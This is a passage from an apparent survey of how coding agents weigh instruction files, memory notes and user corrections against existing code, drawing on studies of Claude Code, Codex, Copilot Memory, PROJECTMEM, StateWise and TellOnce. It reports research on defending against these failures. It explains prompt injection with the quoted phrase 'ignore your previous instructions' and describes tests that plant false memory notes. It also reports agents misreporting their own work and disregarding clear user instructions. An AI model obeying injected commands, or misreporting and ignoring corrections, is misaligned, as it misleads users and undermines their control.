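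Money and configuration were the two exceptions to the general pattern. Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about each. It may have a default way of storing money. If that default is whole cents, it could keep Friday's refunds correct when the old decimal rule is still in CLAUDE.md, but it would work against a user who wanted decimals. The published results don't separate these two cases, and each kind of convention accounts for only about two dozen of Claude Code's choices without the sentence.

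### An earlier result: an outdated standard and no standard

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues had already found in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) that agents follow a written rule when existing code contradicts it. They put ten engineering rules in a file called STYLE.md and set up the existing code to contradict either four or all ten of them. In 39 trials with two harnesses, the agents followed STYLE.md on every decision where it conflicted with the code.

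A model might have done this because the rules were good practice that it would have followed anyway. To rule this out, Mohammadi and colleagues made STYLE.md require the worse practice and had the code use the better one. The agents followed STYLE.md again. They even calculated money with floating-point decimals, although the existing code used whole cents.

They then tested how an outdated standard affects agents' decisions, with ten trials in each of three conditions. Agents chose the better practice in 100 percent of decisions with a correct standard, 33 percent with no standard, and 0 percent with the outdated one. Anthropic likewise tells its users that outdated instructions are "worse than none". But agents that had only the code to go by often didn't pick up its conventions, so correcting an outdated line should work much better than deleting it.

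### Why agents follow the file

Xu and Wu attribute the behavior to how each source reaches the model. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a message ahead of the user's request, with an introduction that includes the words "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex delivers AGENTS.md in a similar message, labeled as instructions but without that emphasis. Code reaches the model only after the agent opens a file with a tool, and it arrives as that tool's result.

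Developers train models to treat these sources differently. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's ranking, the *instruction hierarchy*. System messages come first, followed by messages from the developer, the user and tools. The model should ignore an instruction if it can't follow it without violating higher-ranked ones. The ranking protects against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides a command such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page or file that the agent will read. After training on conflicts between higher- and lower-ranked instructions, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of following the hierarchy rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent.

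This ranking was designed for conflicts between instructions, as were the training sets described in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026). But a line of code that logs a message isn't an instruction to the agent, so the ranking doesn't strictly apply. Xu and Wu's explanation requires that models trained to distrust commands in tool output also give less weight to facts they learn from it. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the user's file contains an explicit request and the code doesn't, so an agent that tries to do what it's told will follow the file regardless of how it receives either one.

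The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Xu and Wu predicted that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that the added sentence would reverse this. Both predictions came true, and the sentence clearly caused the change because it was the only difference between the conditions. But both explanations lead to these predictions. The file arrived as an instruction and the code as tool output in all 320 runs, so the experiment never varied the supposed cause.

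Mohammadi and colleagues' result is some evidence against Xu and Wu's explanation. STYLE.md was an ordinary project file, so the agents presumably had to open it with a tool, as they did the code. If so, they received both as tool output and still followed the written rule over the code every time. However, in at least one of the experiments, the tasks told the agent to reread STYLE.md, which may have given the file the authority of a user's instruction. Mohammadi and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

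*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) did vary where a rule appears, with conflicting rules in different places across 916 runs of nine older models. Rules in project files did as well as rules in the system prompt or the user's request, and better than rules in tool and skill descriptions. So the place matters, but a tool's description is still a set of instructions, unlike the code an agent reads with the tool. A direct test could put the same outdated rule in CLAUDE.md in half the runs and in a file the agent happens to open in the other half.

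Both harnesses place the user's personal file, which contained the added sentence, before the project's file in the same message. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's guidelines give priority to the later of two instructions at the same level if they are equally explicit. By that standard, the project's line should have taken precedence, but the agents usually followed the added sentence, probably because it specifically covers disagreements between documentation and code. Anthropic's warning that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions therefore seems to apply mainly when nobody has stated which one takes precedence.

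### When the file is the newer side

Xu and Wu treated the instruction file, rather than the code, as outdated in all 40 projects, but nothing they describe about the projects would have let an agent work that out. The agent saw a rule for one convention and code that used another. It would have seen the same thing if the user had just revised the rule and nobody had converted the code yet.

If the file had contained the user's latest decision and the code an older convention, the same rates would mean that agents followed the decision in 90.1 percent of choices without the sentence, but followed the older convention in 91.4 percent with it. The sentence would have made agents disregard the revision about as reliably as it made them disregard the outdated rule. This is an inference, because no run included a file newer than the code, but the agents would have had little other information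 to base their choices on.

Suppose the user changes the line in CLAUDE.md from decimals to whole cents on Wednesday and plans to convert the invoice code the following week. On Friday, another session adds refunds. With the sentence, the agent writes refunds in decimals. The program still works, but it now has more code in the format the user abandoned. Without the sentence, the agent writes refunds in cents, as the user decided. But if it doesn't convert the invoice code too, the program subtracts 1999 from 19.99 and the customer appears to have been refunded far too much.

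So the agent can't safely follow either source without considering the other. It should convert the invoices as well, convert amounts where the two parts meet, or ask the user. Codex's tendency to rewrite existing code did a lot of damage in the experiment, but it might be what the user wants here. The original tests would still fail, because they check for 19.99. A failed test shows that the agent changed something the tests depend on, but the user may have asked for that change.

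The second half of the sentence would help, because the agent would report that CLAUDE.md and the code disagree. Xu and Wu suggest that teams use such reports to correct the instruction file, but here that would replace Wednesday's decision with Monday's. The person reading the report has to know whether the file or the code reflects the newer decision, as with a spec that no longer matches its code.

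Real projects often have rules that the code does not yet follow. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries. They confirmed that 33 of them (18 percent) were already broken when they were written. In 26 of those cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. Only 4 of the 184 rules held at first and were broken later.

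One of the broken rules was "Do not import MUI; we are actively removing it". MUI is a library of ready-made buttons, menus and other interface parts. The code imported it in 132 places when the team wrote the rule and in 74 when the study ended, so the team was making progress. An agent told to follow the code would see 74 imports of MUI and might well add another.

For rules of this kind, a conflict usually means that the team hasn't finished a change, or perhaps never started it. The 18 percent doesn't apply to instruction files in general, because Ghimire and Damian searched for words like "never" and "must not", which people tend to use when they want something to stop. When the conflict is over a folder path, the code is almost always right, because it's easy to check whether a folder exists. But the figures are a good reason for makers of agents not to adopt another of Xu and Wu's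 suggestions yet, which is to put "follow the code" in the system prompt for everyone.

### What a precedence rule would need to know

An agent could settle both versions of the invoicing story by looking up the dates in version control. It should follow the code if Monday's line about decimals is older than the conversion to cents, and the file if the line about cents is newer than the invoice code.

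The newest text doesn't always reflect the user's latest decision, though. If an agent mistakenly switched part of the program back to decimals on Thursday, its error would be newer than the user's rule. Reformatting CLAUDE.md can give an old line a new date. In the MUI project, a developer might have fixed a bug in an old screen last week and left its MUI import in place. The agent would also need to know whether a change reflects what the user wanted. *SpecPath* (2026) describes the same difficulty in conversations, where old requests stay in the record after later ones replace them. The agent has to work out which requests still apply, a step the paper calls "active-contract resolution".

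It would also help to know whether a line describes the code or tells the agent what to do. Xu and Wu contrast "Run the tests before you commit", which the agent should simply follow, with "We use print for progress messages", which it can check against the code. They suggest training models to make that check. But many lines could be read either way. "Store money as decimal numbers" might record what the code did on Monday or what the user decided that day.

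The person writing the line can remove this doubt. Ghimire and Damian recommend marking which rules are goals and stating the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change for each. On Wednesday the user could write, "Store money as whole cents. The invoice code still uses decimals and needs converting." An agent that reads this on Friday has no reason to treat the invoice code as evidence against the rule, and it can infer that refunds have to work with both formats for now.

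With lines marked in this way, a more careful precedence rule could tell the agent to follow the file where a line is marked as a goal, follow the code where a line only describes it, and ask when it can't tell. Xu and Wu's results suggest that agents would try to follow such a rule. However, the agent would have to judge every conflict, whereas the sentence Xu and Wu tested resolves every conflict the same way. In an unattended run like theirs, the agent would also have nobody to ask.

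For a change as small as the cents rule, the user can avoid the problem by having the agent update the line and the code in the same session. A team that needs months to remove a library can't do that, but it can enforce the rule with an ordinary code checker that exempts the 74 existing imports and rejects new ones.

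## GitHub Copilot's memory: checking a note against the code before using it

Copilot, GitHub's family of coding agents, has a memory store in which each note about a project lists the lines of code that support it. An agent is supposed to read those lines before relying on the note. This can catch notes that would stay wrong for months in an instruction file. But code shows only how the program works now, so the check can also confirm a decision that the user has dropped. Two later systems, PROJECTMEM and StateWise, handle that case by recording which decision replaced which, or by asking the user.

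### Storing, checking and renewing a note

GitHub published the design in January 2026. Its engineers had considered a background service that would remove duplicate notes, resolve conflicts and delete stale notes. They decided against it because it would be complex and would use a lot of language model time. Checking a note just before using it takes only a few file reads.

An agent saves a note when it discovers something likely to matter for later tasks. Each note has a subject, a fact, citations and a reason. In GitHub's example, Copilot's code review agent looks at a pull request in which an experienced developer changes an API's version number to "v2.1.4" on line 12 of a client file, line 8 of a server file and line 37 of the documentation. The agent saves the fact that the version must match in all three places and cites the three lines. The reason it gives is that a mismatch could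 break the integration or cause subtle bugs.

When another agent starts a session on the same project, the software puts the most recent notes in the agent's context window. Suppose the agent's task is to raise the server's version to 2.2.0. Before using the note, the agent reads the three lines it cites. If they support the note, the agent changes all three numbers and saves the note again, which gives it a new date. If the lines contradict the note or no longer exist, the agent should save a corrected note.

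GitHub also expects the note to help when a less experienced developer changes the version in only one place, because the code review agent can then point out the other two. The three numbers no longer match in that developer's branch, so the agent has to work out whether the code or the note is wrong, and the recorded reason should help it decide.

Line-number citations also break easily. If someone adds a line at the top of the server file, the version moves to line 9 and the agent has to look for it. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) instead stores a fingerprint of the exact content that supported a claim, so software can detect when that content changes.

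### Project facts and user preferences

At first the store held only facts about a single repository. GitHub added personal preferences in May 2026 (GitHub, *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users*, 2026). According to GitHub's documentation, the two kinds of note differ in who receives them and how the agent checks them.

| | Repository facts | User preferences |
|---|---|---|
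| Examples | Coding conventions, architectural decisions, build commands | Commit style, tone of replies |
| Who benefits | Everyone who uses Copilot's memory in that repository | One user, in all their repositories |
| Evidence | Citations to code | Citations that may include the user's own words |
| Check before use | The agent reads the cited code on the current branch | The agent uses its "best judgment" |

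Only people with write access to a repository can cause Copilot to save facts about it. This makes it harder for a stranger to plant a false note that would mislead everyone on the project. Copilot may save facts from pull requests that developers closed without merging, and it relies on checking notes against the code to filter out facts that never became true of the main code.

Wednesday's decision to store money as whole cents doesn't fit either kind of note well. As a repository fact, it would reach the whole team, but it would have to cite code as evidence. As a preference, it could quote the user, but a colleague's agent wouldn't receive it and code review wouldn't use it. It would also apply in the user's other projects, where decimals might be right.

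Asking Copilot to forget a note is not enough to retire it. Since May, Copilot has responded to such requests by down-voting the note, where voting is available, and directing the user to the settings page, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026). The documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, still described this behavior in November. Only someone with administrator access to the repository can permanently delete a repository fact.

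### What GitHub's tests measured

GitHub's biggest concern was that notes might be outdated, wrong or planted by an attacker. To test this, it seeded repositories with false notes that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. GitHub reports that agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the notes, but doesn't give the number of cases. These were the easiest false notes to expose, because checking the cited lines was enough. GitHub reports no test of a note whose citations were still correct after the goal had changed.

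In a second test, agents worked through past tasks in each repository and filled the store themselves. GitHub deliberately included many notes from abandoned branches. With this store, code review's precision (the share of its comments that were right) rose 3 percent and its recall (the share of real problems it found) 4 percent. GitHub doesn't give the starting values.

The strongest evidence comes from A/B tests, in which some users' agents had memory and others' didn't. Developers merged 90 percent of the coding agent's pull requests with memory and 83 percent without. GitHub calls this a 7 percent increase, but it is seven percentage points. The improvement is substantial, since the share that developers didn't merge fell from 17 to 10 percent. For code review, positive feedback rose only from 75 to 77 percent. GitHub reports that chance is very unlikely to explain either difference,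 though it was measuring its own product.

A higher merge rate means developers accepted the agent's work more often, not that the agent followed their revisions. A developer who has forgotten the switch to cents may well merge refund code that uses decimals. The tests also compared memory with no memory, so they can't show how much of the gain came from checking the citations.

Independent results for memory systems other than Copilot's are more mixed. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them with Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent worked through earlier tasks from a real project's history, then attempted a later task with the notes from that work. On 133 tasks that it usually failed without memory, it solved 35.3 percent without notes and at most 42.6 percent with them. On 50 tasks that it usually solved, the average fell from 94.0 to 93.3 percent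 when the notes covered a long stretch of the project's history.

Chen and colleagues also examined failures on tasks that the agent had solved every time without memory. They found 115 failures in which a note had visibly shaped the mistake, typically because the agent treated it as a solution without checking whether it suited the task. This supports GitHub's decision to ask the agent to check a note before using it. But the most common mistake was applying an old solution to the wrong part of the program, and confirming that a cited line still exists wouldn't prevent that.

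### When the code confirms an abandoned goal

Copilot's check works for the invoicing revision without anyone having to remember the old note, as long as the agent converts the code right away. On Monday, an agent notes that the program stores money as decimals and cites the line that saves an invoice's amount. On Wednesday, the agent converts the program to whole cents. On Friday, an agent in a new session loads Monday's note, reads the cited line, sees that the program now uses whole cents, and corrects the note before adding refunds.

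If the user decides on Wednesday to use whole cents but puts off the conversion until the following week, the cited line still stores 19.99 on Friday, so Monday's note passes the check. The agent then writes the refunds in decimals and saves the note again, which gives the abandoned rule a newer date than the decision that replaced it.

A second note about Wednesday's decision might not help, because the only code it could cite contradicts it. An agent that follows GitHub's procedure on Friday could conclude that the cents note is wrong and "correct" it to decimals, removing the only record of what the user wanted. The note would be safer if it marked the cents rule as a goal that the code doesn't meet yet, as in an instruction file. But Friday's agent would have to trust the note, since no line of code can confirm what the user wants.

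An agent's mistake can spread in the same way. If Thursday's agent wrongly changes the program back to decimals, Friday's agent finds that the code contradicts the note about cents. GitHub says that in its test with false notes, the store "self-healed" as agents corrected them. Here, Friday's agent would "correct" the note to match the code, copying the error into the store. VS Code's advice for a wrong convention has the same weakness, because it has users point the agent to the current code and ask it to correct the note.

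A citation to the user's own decision would be better evidence, provided that the agent looks it up. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave language models six inherited notes and let them look up the sources of two before choosing a business action. One note contained a prohibition that a later record had withdrawn, and looking up the note's source also showed the later record. The models looked up that source in about one in five cases, and their decisions followed the outdated note in about three quarters of cases. When the experiment forced one of the two lookups to be that source, decisions consistent with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

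The scenario was artificial, and the models were strictly limited to two lookups. When they could look up four of the six sources, they chose the right one 88.7 percent of the time. Copilot asks its agents to check every note they use, so they should miss fewer. Still, a line of code comes with no later record showing that the user has changed their mind.

### Notes that expire after 28 days

GitHub deletes any note that goes unused for 28 days, and the timer may restart when an agent successfully checks and uses the note. This limits how long a forgotten note can cause trouble, whereas Claude Code's notes stay until someone removes them.

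However, an agent's use of a note is weak evidence that the user still agrees with it. If the user keeps postponing the switch to cents, agents can confirm the decimal note in each session on invoices and restart its timer. A note about a rare task can also expire while it is still correct. Suppose the user decides in January that a yearly tax summary, which the agent will build in December, should leave out canceled invoices. If no agent uses the note in the meantime, GitHub deletes it in February. In December the agent has no sign of the decision, so it becomes a forgotten revision despite having been recorded correctly. A project that nobody touches for a month could lose all its notes.

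VS Code's documentation recommends keeping team-reviewed requirements in version-controlled project documents or instruction files. Lines in these files don't expire, but Copilot doesn't automatically check them against the code, so someone has to remove outdated ones by hand.

### PROJECTMEM: a new decision retires an old one

*PROJECTMEM* (Malo and Qiu, 2026) describes an open-source memory tool in which a later decision can replace an earlier one without deleting it. The tool adds each problem, attempted fix, confirmed fix, decision and note to a log and never edits earlier entries. After each addition, ordinary software rebuilds a summary from the log, and agents have instructions to read the summary at the start of a session. A decision can have a "supersedes" field that identifies the one it replaces. The summary then leaves out the old decision, but a search of the log still finds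 it, labeled as superseded.

In the worked example, a payments program has to recognize repeated requests so that it doesn't charge a customer twice. The first decision is to keep records of requests in Redis, a fast data store, for 24 hours. A later decision moves them to a Postgres database and names the first decision in its supersedes field. An agent that reads the summary afterward finds only the Postgres decision.

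For the invoicing program, Wednesday's decision would replace Monday's immediately, even if nobody had converted any code, so Friday's agent wouldn't need to guess which was current.

This works only if someone fills in the field. Malo and Qiu collected six months of logs from their own work, with 3,228 entries from 27 projects. For three of those months, the field was available, but the instructions that agents read at the start of a session didn't mention it. Only 9 of 390 decisions used it, and 8 of those came from one project within six hours. A user reported that summaries were accumulating contradictory decisions without showing which was current.

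After Malo and Qiu added the field to the instructions, 4 of the next 119 decisions used it. They don't know how many decisions reversed an earlier one, so the low counts may partly reflect a lack of reversals. Also, 17 days of data is too little to show a trend. In two scripted tests, they asked an agent to build a web interface in one language and then told it to switch to another. The agent filled in the field both times without a reminder. An agent may do worse when the user never states the change outright.

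The software that supplies notes to the agent also has to respect a note's retirement. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five other memory systems and found that none always did. Some of PROJECTMEM's own outputs included retired decisions until version 0.3.3.

PROJECTMEM can also warn an agent before it edits a file, for instance that a fix has already failed there. A redesign cut the time for this check from 42.0 seconds to 79 milliseconds on a log of 1,500 entries, which is fast enough to run it before every edit. Malo and Qiu didn't measure whether the warnings prevent repeated mistakes.

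Keeping every decision can make the summary very long. In one long-lived project with 101 decisions still in force, it grew to about 120,000 characters, or roughly 30,000 tokens. Expiry would have kept it shorter but might have deleted decisions that still mattered.

### StateWise: checking the records behind an action

Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, use the current state of a project to check facts, and ask the developer about intentions. Suppose an agent's memory contains an old record that a branch is unprotected, and the agent proposes a force push, which can overwrite the branch's shared history. The team has since protected the branch. StateWise intervenes before the command runs:

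1. It has the agent plan again with one record removed or changed. If the proposed action changes, that record matters.
2. It checks whether the record still holds. Software can look up whether a branch is protected, but for a choice that belongs to the developer, StateWise asks a specific question.
3. It saves the correction and keeps the old record as history.
4. The agent plans again from the corrected memory, and a separate check examines the new action. If an important record is still unresolved, StateWise stops.

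In this example, the agent ends up opening a pull request instead of force-pushing.

Peng and colleagues tested the system on 150 coding cases, mainly with GPT-5.6-sol. The agent had to carry out an operation in 125 of them and stop in the other 25. They compared how the agent did when one important record was correct, wrong or missing.

| Condition | Correct and safe outcome | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
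| Correct record | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong record | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Record removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong record, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Removing the wrong record prevented most unsafe actions but barely helped the agent finish its task. Expiry would probably have a similar effect, since it also removes a record without supplying the right one. With StateWise, the agent did better than when it had a correct record from the start, so the extra planning and checks probably contributed to the gain as well as the repair.

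In a comparison where StateWise reached 88.7 percent, an agent given a general instruction to inspect the workspace and refresh its information reached 42.0 percent. It refreshed anything in only 105 of 150 cases. Copilot's check also depends on the agent following a prompt, but Copilot's notes identify which lines to read.

To test whether corrections last, Peng and colleagues ran 32 sequences of four tasks. They reset the conversation and the workspace between tasks, so only the memory store carried over. Starting from a wrong record, StateWise completed all three later tasks correctly and safely in 90.6 percent of sequences. Agents with correct memory from the start did so in 87.5 percent, and agents left with the wrong record did so in none. These results are much more direct evidence that a correction can survive into later sessions than GitHub's merge rate is.

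The result for the postponed switch to cents would depend on how StateWise classifies Monday's record. If it treats "store money as decimals" as the developer's choice, it can ask the user, who can answer "whole cents". If it treats the record as a fact about the code, it reads the invoice code and confirms decimals, as Copilot would. Developers have to describe in advance the types of record and how to check them.

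The tests used simulated developer answers and only one faulty record per case. Real answers can be as ambiguous as the book authors' reply about their figures, and StateWise might have to stop and wait for an answer during an overnight run.

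## User corrections: how often they are ignored, and an attempt to make them last

StateWise asks the developer when it can't tell whether a record still holds, but users often correct an agent without being asked. Recorded coding sessions contain thousands of these corrections, and many concern an instruction the agent had already received. Carrying a correction into the next session is therefore not enough, so a tool called TellOnce also checks the agent's later work against what the user said. In experiments it considerably reduced violations of users' preferences, but on the harder of two benchmarks agents still violated a preference in a third to two thirds of their answers.

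### Breakdowns in 20,574 recorded sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 repositories. Most of the transcripts came from developers who had saved their chats to GitHub with the tool SpecStory. The other 5,785 came from *SWE-chat*, a collection of sessions that developers had agreed to make public. Users in *SWE-chat* correct the agent, report a failure or interrupt it in 44 percent of turns.

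Tang and colleagues looked for breakdowns by having GPT-5.4 read each session and write a record, with supporting quotations, whenever the developer had to correct the agent. In one session, a developer asked why slide 2 was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the slides' proportions. The developer then said that the whole presentation should be 16:9 landscape. A second pass discarded records that the quotations didn't support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts read 200 of these and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

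GPT-5.4 then labeled what went wrong in each episode and why. An episode can have more than one label, and the table lists only some of the labels.

| | Label | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | The agent violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| What went wrong | The agent misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| What went wrong | The agent misreported its own work | 22.58% |
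| Why | The agent didn't follow an instruction it had clearly received | 36.49% |
| Why | The log doesn't settle the cause | 26.85% |
| Why | The instruction was ambiguous or incomplete | 15.36% |
| Why | The agent lost earlier context | 4.30% |

The two largest figures mostly cover the same episodes, because GPT-5.4 attributed 73.68 percent of the constraint violations to agents not following an instruction they had received. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. Another only had to allow empty values in one database column but turned the change into a full migration.

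The labels don't reliably separate forgetting from disobedience, so they don't support the conclusion that agents seldom forget and often disobey. "Lost context" covers only output that conflicts with something earlier in the same conversation. "Didn't follow an instruction" is a residual label for cases where the instruction was clear and nothing in the log explains the failure. If compaction had removed the instruction from the agent's context, the episode could get either label.

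A forgotten revision from an earlier session might get neither. Suppose Friday's agent doesn't have Wednesday's decision about cents, so it writes the refunds in decimals and the user objects. The transcript would show a request for refunds that doesn't mention a money format, then a correction, so GPT-5.4 would probably label the instruction incomplete. The 4.30 percent figure therefore doesn't estimate how often agents forget between sessions.

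The causes are also the least certain part of the data. Two researchers who labeled the same 100 records agreed on the cause in 65 percent of them, and GPT-5.4 matched their final label in 72 percent. The logs often lack the project files that a developer refers to, so a reader can't tell whether a rule was in CLAUDE.md or whether it loaded. When developers fix a mistake themselves without telling the agent, the logs don't record the correction.

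The number of breakdowns per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them were constraint violations. This would fit models improving faster at writing code than at following instructions. However, the mix of agents and users also changed over those months, which may explain some of the change.

### Why one bad session often follows another

The probability that a session had a breakdown was 0.519 if the previous session in the same repository had one and 0.336 if it did not. Agents forgetting corrections between sessions would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary differences between projects.

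Suppose two projects have 100 sessions each. Breakdowns occur in 60 percent of sessions in the harder project and 20 percent in the easier one, and no session affects the next. Of the 80 sessions with a breakdown, 60 come from the harder project, so the chance of a breakdown in the next session is (60 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.2) / 80, or 0.5. Of the 120 sessions without a breakdown, only 40 come from the harder project, so the chance of a breakdown in the next session is (40 × 0.6 + 80 × 0.2) / 120, or 0.33.

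This is almost the gap that Tang and colleagues found, and it arises without any forgetting. They appear to have pooled all the repositories, so differences in difficulty, or in how readily a developer complains, could account for most of the gap. A bug that takes two days to fix would also add to it.

The same kind of breakdown also tended to recur, especially malformed commands. When two consecutive sessions both had a breakdown and the first included a malformed command, the second included one about four times as often as expected by chance. For example, one agent joined two commands with "&&" in a version of PowerShell that doesn't accept it. Another session on that computer may well fail in the same way, and a line in an instruction file would probably prevent it. But the transcripts don't show whether the developer had already written such a line, so the failure could have occurred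 at any of the four steps from recording a correction to acting on it.

### Having a correction and following it

An experiment can separate these steps by giving the agent the correction and observing what it does. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) started from 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months. They extracted 142 records, each pairing a correction with an agent action that violated it. They set aside 19 of these as tasks, with 29 preference checks, and used the other 123 to build the stores of rules and memories. Six models attempted the tasks.

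| What the agent received | Preference checks passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Up to five notes retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the applicable rules, each with its scope and criteria for checking it | 70.1% |

Mem0 is a memory system that extracts notes from conversations and searches them for ones relevant to the current task. It can fail because the search returns the wrong notes. Agents with all 29 rules in their context window can't fail for that reason, but they still failed 45 percent of the checks. Zhou and colleagues call this the access-compliance gap.

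One of the user's corrections was "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." This rule is easy to understand, but the agent reads it at the start and must act on it at the end, perhaps after dozens of steps, and nothing in the task prompts it to check the folder. The more detailed version specifies when the rule applies (whenever the task may create such files) and what to examine (the finished workspace).

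The percentages describe only this user. Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose complaints the user had repeated, so the percentages are probably lower than they would be for preferences in general. The last step in the table also combines fewer rules, more precise wording and explicit criteria, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in personal assistants. It studied preferences about how an agent should behave, such as reply length and whether to ask before acting. At each decision, the agent had to pick one setting from a list. When the prompt contained the user's current preference, the agent almost always picked correctly. But for five of the settings, including brief replies and hidden reasoning, only 60 percent of the correct picks led to a reply that properly followed the setting. One agent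 chose to hide its reasoning, then added a section called "Why that day" with three reasons.

Agents in that test may have chosen so well because the software made them state a choice when it mattered. Zhou and colleagues' agents had no such prompt and did much worse, even with a complete list of rules. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that a reminder at the right moment helps more than another line in a long file.

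Retrieval remains a separate problem. Li and colleagues examined what three search-based memory systems, including Mem0, gave the agent before it made a choice. An applicable preference appeared in 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for a memory file that the agent always read in full. In two cases that they traced through the stores, all three systems had saved the user's preference but failed to return it.

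### From a correction to a check

Zhou and colleagues designed TellOnce to make user corrections last. It turns a correction into a rule, determines how to check the rule, and intervenes when the agent breaks it. In one of their examples, a user tells the agent, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed."

A language model first reads only the message and decides whether it might contain something worth keeping. If so, it reads the recent conversation to work out what the user is referring to. It must quote the user's exact words to support its interpretation. "In this project" limits the rule to one project. If the user had written "for this refactor only", the rule would have been temporary and TellOnce wouldn't have stored it. TellOnce also stores nothing if the model can't determine what the user wants or where it applies.

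The model then compares the correction with the existing rules. If one of them covers the same requirement, TellOnce keeps or revises that rule instead of adding another. For example, if the user had once asked for fewer comments, the new instruction could become an exception to that rule. TellOnce also retires old decisions in this step.

Next, TellOnce selects a way to check the rule. A few lines of ordinary code can check a word limit, but judging whether a comment still explains a workaround takes a language model. TellOnce writes instructions for that model, which define when the check applies, what it requires and when it fails. It applies when an edit affects such a comment in this project, requires the text from before and after the edit, and fails if the workaround remains but the comment no longer explains it.

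Before using the check, TellOnce writes three to nine test cases for it. A separate model call labels the cases without seeing the expected answers, and if any label disagrees with the expected answer, TellOnce revises the check. The check must then give the right answer on every case. If no version succeeds within three rounds, TellOnce keeps a clear rule as text only and deactivates an unclear one.

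In a later session, the agent edits a file containing the comment "Retry once because the legacy proxy closes idle connections." It deletes the comment but keeps the retry code. The check fails, and TellOnce prompts the agent to restore the explanation. A reworded comment with the same reason would pass. If the software never captured the old comment, the result is "unknown" and the edit goes through. In the main experiments, TellOnce could request up to three revisions per user message, and the agent could appeal once if it thought the check was wrong.

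Zhou and colleagues also tested the parts separately. On 192 prepared instructions, the model stored 113 of the 120 that should last and none of the 48 that applied only to the current task. Building checks was harder. Of the 12 rules that software could check, 8 got a check that passed all its test cases. The other 4 would have to rely on text, which agents follow less reliably.

The plugin Zhou and colleagues released is weaker than the version in their experiments. In Claude Code it uses hooks, which can stop the agent from finishing when a simple programmed check fails. A check that relies on a language model only produces an alert for later turns. The rule about workaround comments relies on a language model, so the agent could finish without the comment and receive the reminder afterward.

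### Results with simulated users

To test whether learned rules help in later work, Zhou and colleagues let agents learn from corrections in one set of tasks, froze the stored rules, then gave the agents new tasks with no further corrections. They used two existing benchmarks and added their own user preferences to both.

*ClawArena* (Ji, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) simulates workplaces in which messages and documents contradict each other and new evidence arrives over time. For example, an outage lasted four minutes according to a direct message and 47 according to a monitoring log. Zhou and colleagues used 8 of these scenarios for learning and 16 for testing. The travel-planning tasks came from *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which people join a group trip one after another. A newcomer may want to have dinner with an earlier traveler or stay in a better hotel than that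 traveler's. Zhou and colleagues used 30 trips for learning and 60 for testing.

The table shows the share of answers that violated at least one of the user's preferences. All three columns use the rules TellOnce had learned, but only the last includes checks and repairs.

| Benchmark | Model | All rules as text | Relevant rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
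| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.7% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.3% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 16.8% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.9% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

With PGMem, the best competing memory system, 73.6 percent of Luna's ClawArena answers and 81.5 percent of Sol's still contained violations. TellOnce roughly halved both rates. A plain list of the learned rules, without any checking, produced about half of that improvement, lowering Luna's rate to 54.6 percent and Sol's to 58.7. The list may have done better than PGMem because PGMem retrieved only one passage at a time. For Haiku, the weakest model at following preferences, nearly all of the improvement came from the checks.

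On MemoryArena the checks made little difference, since agents given the relevant rules as text already violated a preference in only 14 to 17 percent of answers. TellOnce barely affected how well agents did the tasks, with scores within about 1.6 percentage points of the strongest alternative in all six settings.

An answer counts as a violation in these figures even if the agent broke just one of several preferences, so 34.7 percent doesn't mean that Luna ignored a third of what the user wanted. Still, a user who has already corrected the agent would find something to correct again in about a third of Luna's answers and two-thirds of Haiku's.

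One model, GPT-6 Luna, played the user, learned the rules, checked the agent's work and scored the results. When scoring, it wasn't told which method had produced an answer or what the checks had found. But if the model misjudges some kind of comment or table, it will tend to make the same mistake when checking and when scoring. TellOnce would then repair answers until they satisfied the model that scores them, an advantage the other methods didn't have. Using a different model or people to score the answers would make the comparison fairer. TellOnce also used extra computation that Zhou and colleagues didn't give the other systems.

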